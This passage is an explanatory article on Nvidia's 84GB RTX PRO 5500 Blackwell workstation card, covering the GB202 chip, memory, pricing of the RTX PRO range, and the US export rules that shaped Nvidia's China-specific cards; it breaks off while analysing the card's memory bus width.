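# Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU

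## Workstation GPUs and Nvidia's range before September 2026

The RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition is a professional graphics card with 84GB of memory. Nvidia listed it on its website in mid-September 2026. In October, Reuters reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered millions of the cards, which are among the most powerful Nvidia products they can still buy under US export rules. The card joined a line of workstation products that Nvidia had been selling since spring 2025, and it uses the same chip as the larger models in that line and Nvidia's top gaming card.

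### The chip

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Its thousands of small arithmetic units apply the same instruction to different numbers, whereas a central processor (CPU) has comparatively few cores, each good at working through a long chain of varied instructions. GPUs suit graphics because millions of pixels need much the same arithmetic. They also suit AI because neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices.

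GB202 is the largest graphics chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 92.2 billion transistors and an area of 750 square millimeters. It is built from repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are the closest thing on a GPU to CPU cores, according to *Blackwell*, Chips and Cheese's technical analysis of the chip. A complete GB202 has 192 SMs. According to Nvidia's whitepaper on the architecture, each SM contains 128 CUDA cores, four tensor cores, a ray-tracing unit and some fast memory of its own. A CUDA core, named after Nvidia's programming platform, does ordinary arithmetic on one pair of numbers at a time. A tensor core multiplies whole blocks of a matrix and adds up the results, so tensor cores do most of the computation when the GPU runs an AI model.

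Nvidia's published peak speeds follow from these counts. The RTX PRO 6000, the top workstation card, has 24,064 working CUDA cores that run at up to 2.617 billion cycles a second. Each core can do a multiplication and an addition in one cycle, which count as two operations, so together they peak at 126 trillion operations a second. The card's tensor cores reach 504 trillion with 16-bit numbers, 1,008 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 2,015 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia doubles the 4-bit figure, to about 4,030 trillion, for matrices with sparsity, which here means that half the entries are zeros in a regular pattern that the hardware can skip. Nvidia advertises the doubled figure as "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations a second), but a model without this pattern can reach at most half of it.

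No card in the range has all 192 SMs switched on. Manufacturing leaves small defects scattered across a silicon wafer, and a chip as large as GB202 is a big target for them. A defect in one SM need not spoil the other 191, so Nvidia can turn off the faulty one, turn off enough sound ones to bring every chip in a product to the same count, and sell the result. Chips with more damage go into cheaper products, and so can perfectly good chips if that is where the demand is. The trade calls this sorting "binning". TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gives the counts: 188 SMs in the RTX PRO 6000, 170 in the RTX 5090 gaming card and 110 in the RTX PRO 5000. (Nvidia's whitepaper describes the RTX PRO 6000 in one place as using the full chip, but its specification table has 188.)

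### Memory

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so its memory capacity, measured in gigabytes, limits the size of the 3D scene or AI model it can handle. If a project exceeds that capacity, the card has to fetch the rest from the computer's main memory over a much slower connection. Render and simulation times then usually rise sharply, according to CG Channel's *NVIDIA launches 72GB RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU* (2025).

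Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the GPU can read from its memory each second. It equals the number of data lines between the GPU and its memory times the speed of each line. GB202 has sixteen memory controllers with 32 lines each, for a total of 512. In the RTX PRO 6000, each line carries 28 gigabits a second, so the bandwidth is 512 × 28 ÷ 8, or 1,792 gigabytes a second. The RTX PRO 5000 uses twelve of the controllers, and the same calculation gives 1,344 gigabytes a second. For a language model, bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed, because the GPU must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text.

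Stray radiation or electrical noise occasionally flips a bit in memory. An error-correcting code (ECC) guards against this by storing a few check bits computed from the data. When the data is read, the memory repeats the computation, and the pattern of any mismatch shows which bit to correct. ECC used to be a good reason to pay for a workstation card, but it is a weaker one now because GDDR7, the memory on Blackwell graphics cards, corrects single-bit errors inside the memory chips. Nvidia says this correction is always on in gaming cards too, without slowing them down. The professional cards add a stronger checksum for detecting errors.

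Data-center AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 and B300 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR7. Both kinds of memory store bits in the same sort of cell, but they connect to the processor differently. GDDR7 chips sit in their own packages on the circuit board around the GPU. The board has room for only a limited number of lines, so each line has to be very fast. GDDR7 reaches the necessary speed by using three voltage levels instead of the usual two. A pair of successive signals then has nine possible combinations, enough to encode three bits. The older GDDR6X carried more bits per signal by using four levels, but three are easier to tell apart amid electrical noise, so GDDR7's lines can run faster.

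HBM is fast because it transfers many bits in parallel. The manufacturer stacks memory dies and mounts the stacks beside the processor in the same package, where a layer of silicon provides thousands of very short connections. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second this way, about 2.7 times as much as the RTX PRO 6000. HBM is harder to manufacture because both the stacking and the packaging need specialized production lines, which GDDR7 cards don't require.

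### Training, inference and precision

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, by repeatedly adjusting them using examples. Inference is using the trained model to produce answers without changing its parameters.

Precision is the number of bits that the computer spends on each parameter. Developers generally publish models at 16 bits. Anyone can then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, a step called quantization, which resembles the compression of an image file. The memory needed follows from dividing by eight, the number of bits in a byte:

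| Precision | Memory for one billion parameters | Memory for 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 2GB | 140GB |
| 8 bits | 1GB | 70GB |
| 4 bits | 0.5GB | 35GB |

Real 4-bit models are a little larger because small groups of parameters share a scaling factor, which also takes up space. Inference needs some extra memory for the text or images being processed, and training needs far more. One common training method stores 16 bytes per parameter: a 16-bit copy of the parameter, a 16-bit record of which way to adjust it, and three 32-bit numbers for bookkeeping. At that rate, one billion parameters take 16GB before any data is loaded. A single workstation card is therefore mainly suited to inference and to adjusting existing models.

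Blackwell is the first generation of Nvidia workstation cards whose tensor cores handle 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), a format that uses some of its bits to store a number's scale. FP4 saves memory and, as the tensor-core figures above suggest, also speeds up computation. In Nvidia's example, an RTX PRO 6000 takes just over 7 seconds to generate a picture with the image generator FLUX.dev at 16 bits and 3.3 seconds at 4 bits. Nvidia also says that careful quantization to 4 bits loses virtually no quality, but how well this holds depends on the model and the task.

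### Workstation cards, gaming cards and data-center accelerators

The RTX PRO 6000 has only 11% more SMs than the RTX 5090 gaming card and the same memory bandwidth. The difference that matters for AI work is memory, with 96GB on the RTX PRO 6000 and 32GB on the RTX 5090. Owners of the RTX PRO 6000 and 5000 can also divide one card into isolated parts for several users, which Nvidia does not offer on the RTX 5090.

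The rest of the difference is largely software and support. Nvidia maintains a separate line of drivers, the programs through which applications control a card, for professional use. The makers of design and engineering software test their products with particular cards and drivers and certify the combinations that work. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO*, a sales page from a company that makes and distributes the cards, leads with these certifications and "enterprise-grade support". These may matter a good deal to an engineering firm, but someone who wants to run a language model has less use for them and mostly pays for the memory.

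Data-center accelerators differ from both in their memory and in the links between chips. A model too large for one GPU has to run across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's data-center chips do this over NVLink, a fast private connection. The version that joins a Blackwell GPU to its companion CPU carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, according to slides Nvidia (2025) presented at the Hot Chips conference. The RTX PRO cards have no NVLink and communicate through the computer's PCI Express 5.0 slots, each of which carries roughly 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Several such cards in one machine can serve several users well, but they are much worse at acting as one large GPU.

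### The range from March 2025

Nvidia announced the Blackwell workstation range in March 2025. The 96GB RTX PRO 6000 came first, in April, with twice the memory of its predecessor and nearly twice the bandwidth. The 48GB RTX PRO 5000 and two smaller cards with a less powerful chip followed later in the year. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM* noted when the range was announced that Nvidia had set no recommended prices.

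The RTX PRO 6000 comes in three editions, which differ mainly in power and cooling. The Workstation Edition draws up to 600 watts, and its fans blow air straight through the card. AEC Magazine's *Nvidia RTX Pro Blackwell* observed that few desktop computers could cope with the heat of several of these cards. The smaller Max-Q edition addresses this problem by drawing 300 watts, and a workstation can hold up to four. Its peak clock speed is 2.28 GHz, about 13% below the Workstation Edition's 2.617 GHz. The Server Edition has no fans and relies on the server's airflow, with a power limit between 400 and 600 watts. Gupte, in *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, a post on Nvidia's blog, presents it as a data-center GPU for both AI and graphics. It has the same GDDR7 memory and four display outputs as the workstation cards, so the boundary between the product classes is loose.

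In December 2025 Nvidia added a 72GB version of the RTX PRO 5000. It has the same 110 SMs, bandwidth and power limit as the 48GB card, and half as much memory again. In its announcement Nvidia explained the addition by the growth of AI agents, which often keep several models and data sources in memory at once. (The announcement credits the card with 2,142 AI TOPS, and Nvidia's product page with 2,064. Neither page explains the gap, which is too small to matter to a buyer.)

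The 72GB card cost more than twice as much as the 48GB card for 50% more memory. CG Channel lists the 48GB card at $4,569 and found the 72GB card at $9,999 from the reseller SHI. Before the 72GB card had a price, TechRadar's *Great news Nvidia finally has a 72GB graphics card* listed the 48GB card at $4,199.99. Raising that price in proportion to memory would have put the 72GB card at about $6,300.

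AI data centers were buying memory faster than manufacturers could make it, and the price of the RTX PRO 6000, which had launched at $8,565, rose with the price of its parts. In June 2026 Nvidia was asking $13,250 for the Workstation and Max-Q editions on its online store, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPU pricing to $13,250*, although the retailer Newegg had the Workstation Edition for about $1,150 less. By mid-August the price was $16,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*. That was 87% above the launch price. The increase had not reversed by early December, when B&H Photo Video's *Professional Series Cards* page listed the Max-Q edition on sale at $16,299.99, marked down from $17,499.

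| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power | Street price and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5000, 48GB | 48GB | 1,344 GB/s | 300W | $4,569 (2025, at launch) |
| RTX PRO 5000, 72GB | 72GB | 1,344 GB/s | 300W | $9,999 (December 2025) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 96GB | 1,792 GB/s | 300W | $8,565 (March 2025); $13,250 (June 2026); $16,300 (December 2026) |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | 96GB | 1,792 GB/s | 600W | $8,565 (March 2025); $13,250 (June 2026); $16,000 (August 2026) |
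| RTX PRO 6000 Server | 96GB | — | 600W | $14,999 (June 2026) |

The 96GB RTX PRO 6000 has much more computing power than the 72GB card. Its memory and bandwidth are each a third higher, but it has 71% more SMs, 188 compared with 110. The only workstation card Nvidia sold between them was the RTX PRO 6000D, a 156-SM model only for China. Nvidia used chips with 170 working SMs mainly in the RTX 5090. The difference in price was much less clear, at least at first, because the 72GB card cost more in December 2025 than the RTX PRO 6000 had at launch.

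The memory design also allows for a card between 72GB and 96GB. Each of GB202's memory controllers can serve two chips, one on each side of the board, and the largest GDDR7 chips in these cards hold 3GB. Twelve controllers therefore give 72GB, fourteen give 84GB and sixteen give 96GB.

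## US export limits and the cards built to fit them, 2022 to mid-2026

Nvidia needs a US government license to sell its faster chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decides which chips need one. It set its first limits on AI chips in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. Nvidia has usually responded with a slower product that falls just below the new limit and needs no license. The RTX PRO 6000D, which has 84GB of memory like the RTX PRO 5500, is one of these products.

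### October 2022: speed and links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by the role of advanced chips in weapons design, other military work and surveillance. The rule required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches exactly 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

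The condition on links made sense because companies train the largest models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links hold back the whole group. But it also gave Nvidia an easy way to comply. The A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, left the computing units unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800.

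Gaming and workstation cards did not need even this change. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, scored higher than the A100, but it has no NVLink and its PCI Express connection carries only about 64 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could keep selling it in China. BIS did not count traffic between a chip and its memory toward the 600-gigabyte-a-second threshold.

### October 2023: total processing performance

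Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that some chips below the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17 of that year, therefore dropped the condition on links, so computing speed could be enough to bring a chip under the controls. BIS also extended the license requirement to many more countries, partly because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. For China, it would refuse licenses by default.

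The new measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations on a datasheet, so TPP is the datasheet speed times the number of bits.

BIS calculates TPP from the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises for dense matrices, without sparsity. If a chip works at several precisions, BIS uses the highest resulting TPP.

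Halving a Blackwell card's AI TOPS removes the effect of sparsity, and multiplying the result by 4, the number of bits, gives its TPP. PNY's datasheet *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* lists 4,000 AI TOPS, which gives a TPP of 8,000 (4,000 ÷ 2 × 4). The TPP limit of 4,800 corresponds to 2,400 AI TOPS.

| Card | AI TOPS | TPP | Compared with 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5000 | 2,142 | 4,284 | 11% below |
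| RTX 5090 D | 2,375 | 4,750 | 1% below |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 6,704 | 40% above |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 67% above |

For the RTX PRO 5000, the table uses the higher of Nvidia's two figures. The lower one, 2,064, also appears in a July 2026 Nvidia datasheet and gives a TPP of 4,128. The card is below the limit with either figure.

A card's TPP is almost the same whether it is calculated from its 4-bit speed, which is by far its highest, or from its speed at another precision. Each time the number of bits halves, the tensor cores run about twice as fast, so speed multiplied by bits stays about the same. The RTX PRO 6000's detailed speeds give a TPP of about 8,060 at 4, 8 and 16 bits.

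### Why the workstation label matters

A limit on TPP alone would have had an obvious weakness, since a buyer could put together many small chips that each fall below it. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. A chip for data centers comes under the controls if it meets any one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
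- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more

BIS did not want these lower limits to cover more and more gaming and workstation products as chips improved, so it exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

For cards with the GB202 chip, the exemption doubles the TPP that Nvidia can sell in China without a license. The chip measures 750 square millimeters, so a TPP of 2,400 gives a density of exactly 3.2. A GB202 card marketed for data centers would therefore come under the controls at a TPP of 2,400, whereas a workstation card can go up to 4,800. The RTX PRO 5000 has a density of about 5.7 and depends entirely on the exemption.

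The line between the two categories is not very clear. A company can put workstation cards in a server room, and BIS had no numerical test for what a product is "designed or marketed" to do. BIS asked the public how to define the phrase more precisely.

BIS also created a lighter procedure, called Notified Advanced Computing, for gaming and workstation chips at or above 4,800. Exporters would notify BIS before the first shipment, and if the government did not object within 25 days, they could ship without a license, except to military users. Less powerful data-center chips also qualified. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

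### The RTX 4090 D and the H20

The RTX 4090 was now above the limit. Its tensor cores do not support 4-bit floating point, so Nvidia counted its 1,321 AI TOPS at 8 bits. Halving that and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284. Nvidia could have tried the notification procedure, but it instead released the RTX 4090 D in China at the end of December 2023. This card has 114 working SMs, down from the original's 128, and a TPP of about 4,708. Nvidia kept the 24GB of memory and its full bandwidth. Presumably it preferred selling a card that was 11% slower to risking a government objection.

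Nvidia had to cut performance much further for the H20 because data-center chips could not use the exemption. The H20 is based on the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800. Its own TPP is 2,368, 85% lower and just under the limit of 2,400. The chip measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9, also just below the relevant limit of 3.2.

Nvidia compensated with more and faster memory, which the 2023 rule did not restrict. The H20 has 96GB and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 80GB and 3,350 on the original H100. It was therefore poor for training but good for inference.

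Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, according to Heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). By early 2025 they were ordering more H20s to run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Heise adds that many people expected President Trump's new administration to restrict the chip, which may also have encouraged companies to order early.

### April 2025: memory bandwidth

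On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also applied to AMD's competing MI308 chip and that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported in its quarterly results in May that the charge was $4.5 billion, covering unsold chips and commitments to suppliers. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the same quarter.

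In a filing to US securities regulators, Nvidia (2025) said the requirement covered the H20 and any other circuit that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use such chips in a supercomputer.

Nvidia's filing contains no numerical limit. News reports from August 2025 put the limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes a second, the figure usually cited. That figure does not follow from the filing, because the H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times as high. Read literally, the filing seems to allow Nvidia to sell a card with 1,792 gigabytes a second.

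Nvidia's products are better evidence for the figure. In January 2025 it launched the RTX 5090 D, a Chinese version of the RTX 5090. The card has the same number of CUDA cores and the same memory as the original, but Nvidia slowed its tensor cores by 29% to bring its total processing performance (TPP) down to 4,750. That satisfied the 2023 rule, but its memory bandwidth was still 1,792 gigabytes a second.

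Nvidia reportedly stopped delivering the RTX 5090 D to China after the US government restricted the H20 (3DTested, 2025). The same article describes plans for a replacement with the same number of cores and power limit, but with 24GB of memory on 384 data lines. At 28 gigabits a second per line, the memory can transfer 1,344 gigabytes a second. Nvidia released this card in August 2025 as the RTX 5090 D V2.

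The figure of 1,400 gigabytes a second is probably right, or close, even though the government did not publish it. Nvidia would have had little reason to redesign only the RTX 5090 D's memory if the limit concerned something else, and the RTX PRO 6000D's bandwidth is also just below that figure. The change to the RTX 5090 D also suggests that the limit applies to gaming and workstation cards as well as data-center chips, as the words "any other circuits" in Nvidia's filing imply.

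The table shows how closely Nvidia's reductions followed the quantity each rule measured. The first number in each pair is for the original product.

| Product for China | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Other main reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992, unchanged | unchanged | links from 600 to 400 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 5,284 → 4,708 | unchanged | 128 → 114 SMs |
| H20 | 15,800 → 2,368 | 3,350 → 4,000 GB/s | — |
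| RTX 5090 D | 6,704 → 4,750 | 1,792 GB/s, unchanged | — |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 6,704 → 4,750 | 1,792 → 1,344 GB/s | 32GB → 24GB |
| RTX PRO 6000D | 8,000 → unpublished | 1,792 → about 1,400 GB/s | 188 → 156 SMs; 96GB → 84GB |

### The RTX PRO 6000D

Nvidia designed the RTX PRO 6000D, which some reports call the RTX 6000D, to win back some of the sales it had lost with the H20. Notebookcheck (2025) reported mid-year that Nvidia planned to start shipping the card in the third quarter and to deliver up to two million units by the end of December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the card to important partners in July, on his third visit to China that year.

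The RTX 6000D is a reduced RTX PRO 6000. Its 156 enabled SMs contain 19,968 CUDA cores, 17% fewer than in the original. A teardown video showed 28 memory chips, four fewer than in the original, according to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*. These chips need only fourteen of GB202's memory controllers, so the card has a 448-bit memory bus.

Removing two controllers was not enough to meet a limit of 1,400 gigabytes a second. At 28 gigabits per line, the speed in the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition, 448 lines carry 1,568 gigabytes a second. But Nvidia already had a product with slower memory. The datasheet for the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition from Nvidia (2025) lists 1,597 gigabytes a second over 512 lines, or about 25 gigabits per line. At that speed 448 lines carry 1,397 gigabytes a second, almost exactly the 1,398 in news reports about the 6000D.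 (Notebookcheck's early report had 1,100.)

Nvidia could also have kept all 96GB of memory and slowed each data line to just under 22 gigabits a second. One advantage of disabling two memory controllers instead is that Nvidia can use chips with a defect in that area.

Cutting the SMs to 156 was not enough either, because that change alone would leave the card with a TPP of about 6,600. Nvidia also had to lower the clock speed, limit the tensor cores as it did in the RTX 5090 D, or do both. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* mentions lower clock speeds. To reach a TPP of 4,800 through clock speed alone, Nvidia would have had to cut the peak from 2.6 GHz to below 1.9 GHz, so it probably limited the tensor cores too.

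Tom's Hardware observes that Nvidia's cards for China usually lose much more AI performance than ordinary computing performance. The 6000D came out slightly ahead of the RTX 5090 D in Geekbench's OpenCL test, but that test measures ordinary computing, so it is a poor guide to how well the card runs language models.

Nvidia did not publish formal specifications for the card, so it is unclear which TPP limit applied. The limit for a workstation product was 4,800, but TweakTown describes a fanless card aimed at servers. If BIS had considered it a data-center product, the limit would have been 2,400.

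### Weak demand in 2025

In September 2025, two people involved in procurement told the *South China Morning Post* that demand from Chinese companies was tepid and that the 6000D was "expensive for what it does", according to Tom's Hardware. The card reportedly cost about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. The RTX 5090, which the US did not allow to be sold in China, cost roughly half as much on the grey market and was by some measures faster at the inference tasks for which Nvidia had built the 6000D.

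The RTX 5090 has more SMs and higher memory bandwidth than the 6000D, and no artificial limit on its tensor cores, so it is the better card for models that fit in its 32GB of memory. The 6000D's 84GB is an advantage for larger models, but a buyer could get two RTX 5090s for the same money and split some of those models between them.

Buyers may also have been waiting for the H20. In July the US had signaled that it might allow its sale again as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025). The H20 reads its memory almost three times as fast as the 6000D and has NVLink, so it was worth the wait for companies that mainly needed inference.

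The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX PRO 6000D. Tom's Hardware suggested that this ban might be the real reason for the weak demand.

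The ban and the price are difficult to separate as causes, and I don't think the evidence supports choosing only one. The ban would have stopped the largest buyers at any price, and some of them may have known it was coming. But the complaint about price was reasonable given what the RTX 5090 cost, and Reuters still gave price as the reason more than a year later, according to the Korean news report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026).

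### January 2026: case-by-case review of the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is far more powerful than anything Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It has the same computing speed as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

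The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a revised license review policy into effect on January 15, 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In a BIS press release (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

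Under the policy, the exporter has to show that the sale will not delay orders from US customers or take manufacturing capacity away from them. It can ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped for use in the US. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples before export. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first.

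The RTX PRO 6000 is also well within the new limits, and it was already on sale in the US, as the rule requires. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell the full 96GB card in China. But Nvidia would have to meet the same conditions as for an H200, whereas a card below the older limits needs no license. BIS expected only about 100 more license applications a year.

US permission to sell the H200 was of limited use to Nvidia if the Chinese government did not want companies to buy it. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a remark by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was "rejecting" the chip.

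### May 2026: Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Some Chinese companies also bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The 2023 rule required a license for such sales if the ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved the requirement for some chips into a new regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation, and it issued no formal replacement. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), companies then began to ask whether the older requirement still applied.

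Officials came to fear that Chinese companies had used the uncertainty to legally buy servers with Nvidia's best Blackwell chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, mentions Singapore and Malaysia as places where this could have happened and Alibaba as a company that could have done it. On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington.

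BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday. Its guidance stated that exporters must obtain a license for advanced chips if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer itself is located. BIS maintained that this had been the law without interruption since November 2023, though some officials in the administration privately disagreed. (Tech Times describes a gap of nearly 18 months, but only about twelve passed between the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and the new guidance.)

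The guidance applies only to chips above the limits, so a Chinese company can still buy a card below them without a US license, at home or through a subsidiary. BIS probably made these slower cards more attractive by making the best Blackwell chips harder to get abroad.

### The RTX PRO 6000D after production ended

After Nvidia discontinued the RTX PRO 6000D, the card's price in China doubled, according to Kwon, who cites Reuters. US restrictions had continued, and Chinese companies were increasingly short of computing power. Many of the companies that had considered the 6000D too expensive in 2025 now had fewer alternatives, which helps explain their interest in the RTX PRO 5500, a card with similar performance.

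## September 2026: the card and its specifications

Nvidia released the RTX PRO 5500 by putting a product page on its website. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reported the card on Monday, September 14, and knew of no press release or formal announcement. A Chinese news report, 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), appeared at 13:23 that Monday in Beijing, so the page was already up on Sunday evening in California, where Nvidia is based. Nine months earlier, Nvidia had published an announcement for the 72GB RTX PRO 5000 that explained who needed the extra memory.

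According to 中华网, Nvidia designed the new card for rack-mounted workstations, to speed up AI agents, physics simulation and graphics for teams that need a lot of computing power. These are professional computers in flat cases like a server's. They usually stand in a machine room, and people use them over a network from their desks.

| Specification | RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|
| Chip | GB202 with 170 of 192 SMs |
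| CUDA cores | 21,760 |
| Tensor cores | 680 |
| Memory | 84GB of GDDR7 with ECC |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s |
| Memory bus | 416 bits according to PNY, but probably 448 |
| Maximum power | 600W |
| Cooling | air or liquid |
| Connection to the computer | PCI Express 5.0, 16 lanes |
| Video engines | three encoders, three decoders |
| Display outputs | four DisplayPort 2.1b |

### The chip

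The RTX PRO 5500 has the same number of working SMs as the RTX 5090. With 128 CUDA cores and four tensor cores in each SM, 170 SMs give the totals in the table. Other GB202 cards have more or fewer:

| Card | SMs | Share of the full chip | CUDA cores | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 188 | 98% | 24,064 | 96GB |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 170 | 89% | 21,760 | 84GB |
| RTX 5090 | 170 | 89% | 21,760 | 32GB |
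| RTX PRO 6000D | 156 | 81% | 19,968 | 84GB |
| RTX PRO 5000 | 110 | 57% | 14,080 | 48GB or 72GB |

As Lilly remarks, the RTX PRO 5500's hardware is closer to the top of Nvidia's workstation range than its mid-range name suggests. The card has 55% more SMs than the RTX PRO 5000 and only 10% fewer than the RTX PRO 6000. It also has 9% more than the RTX PRO 6000D, the earlier card for China with the same amount of memory.

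TechRadar lists 96MB of L2 cache for both the RTX PRO 5500 and the RTX 5090. All the SMs share this fast on-chip memory, which reduces how often they wait for the GDDR7. The figure is somewhat doubtful for the RTX PRO 5500 because Nvidia's chips divide the L2 cache among the memory controllers. 96MB splits evenly among the RTX 5090's sixteen controllers, but the new card has either thirteen or fourteen, and neither number divides 96MB evenly. TechRadar may have assumed that the cards have the same cache because they have the same number of SMs.

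Using fewer memory controllers gives Nvidia some flexibility in manufacturing. An RTX 5090 needs all sixteen, so Nvidia can't use a chip with 170 good SMs and one bad memory controller in that card, but can use it in an RTX PRO 5500. There are probably not many such chips, though, and most of the chips in the RTX PRO 5500 would presumably have worked in an RTX 5090 too.

### Power, cooling and connections

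The RTX PRO 5500 can draw 600 watts, as much as the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition and twice as much as the RTX PRO 5000. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, according to TechRadar.

Almost all of this power turns into heat, and the card's cooling suits a rack better than a desktop. The fans on the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition blow air straight through the card into the case, so in a row of these cards, each would heat the air that the next one takes in. TechRadar says the RTX PRO 5500 has either a blower or liquid cooling. A blower is a fan that pushes air along the card and out the back of the case, so neighboring cards get less of the heat. Liquid cooling pumps liquid through a metal plate on the chip to carry the heat away.

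A machine with four of these cards would need 2,400 watts for the GPUs alone. An ordinary American wall socket supplies at most 1,800 watts, so the machine would need the kind of electrical supply found in a server room.

The card plugs into a PCI Express 5.0 slot with 16 lanes, which carries about 64GB a second in each direction. Filling the card's 84GB of memory from the computer's main memory therefore takes at least 1.3 seconds. The GPU can read the same amount from its own memory in 0.06 seconds.

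Separate circuits on the chip compress and decompress video, so these tasks take up little of the SMs' time. The RTX PRO 5500 has three encoders and three decoders, according to 中华网. The RTX PRO 5000 also has three of each, and Nvidia's product page for the RTX PRO 6000 lists four of each. The RTX PRO 5500's encoders and decoders support 4:2:2 video in the H.264 and HEVC formats, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026). Many professional cameras record in 4:2:2, which keeps twice as much color detail as the 4:2:0 video on streaming services. The four display outputs support up to 8K at 240 frames a second or 16K at 60.

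### The width of the memory bus

Launch reports gave a memory bus width (the number of data lines between the GPU and its memory) that did not fit the card's other specifications. Nvidia gives the memory capacity and bandwidth. According to Lilly, it does not give the bus width, but its partner PNY lists it as 416 bits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory*, was right to find this number puzzling.

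TechRadar reports that the card has 28 memory chips of 3GB each, split across both sides of the board. Two chips on the same memory controller share its 32 data lines, so the second adds capacity but no bandwidth. In pairs, the 28 chips need 14 controllers, which gives a memory bus of 14 × 32 = 448 bits.

A bus of 416 bits has only thirteen controllers. They can serve at most 26 chips, which would hold 78GB if each had 3GB.

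The bandwidth provides another check, because it implies a different speed per line for each bus width:

- 448 lines: 1,398 × 8 ÷ 448 = 24.96 gigabits a second
- 416 lines: 1,398 × 8 ÷ 416 = 26.88 gigabits a second

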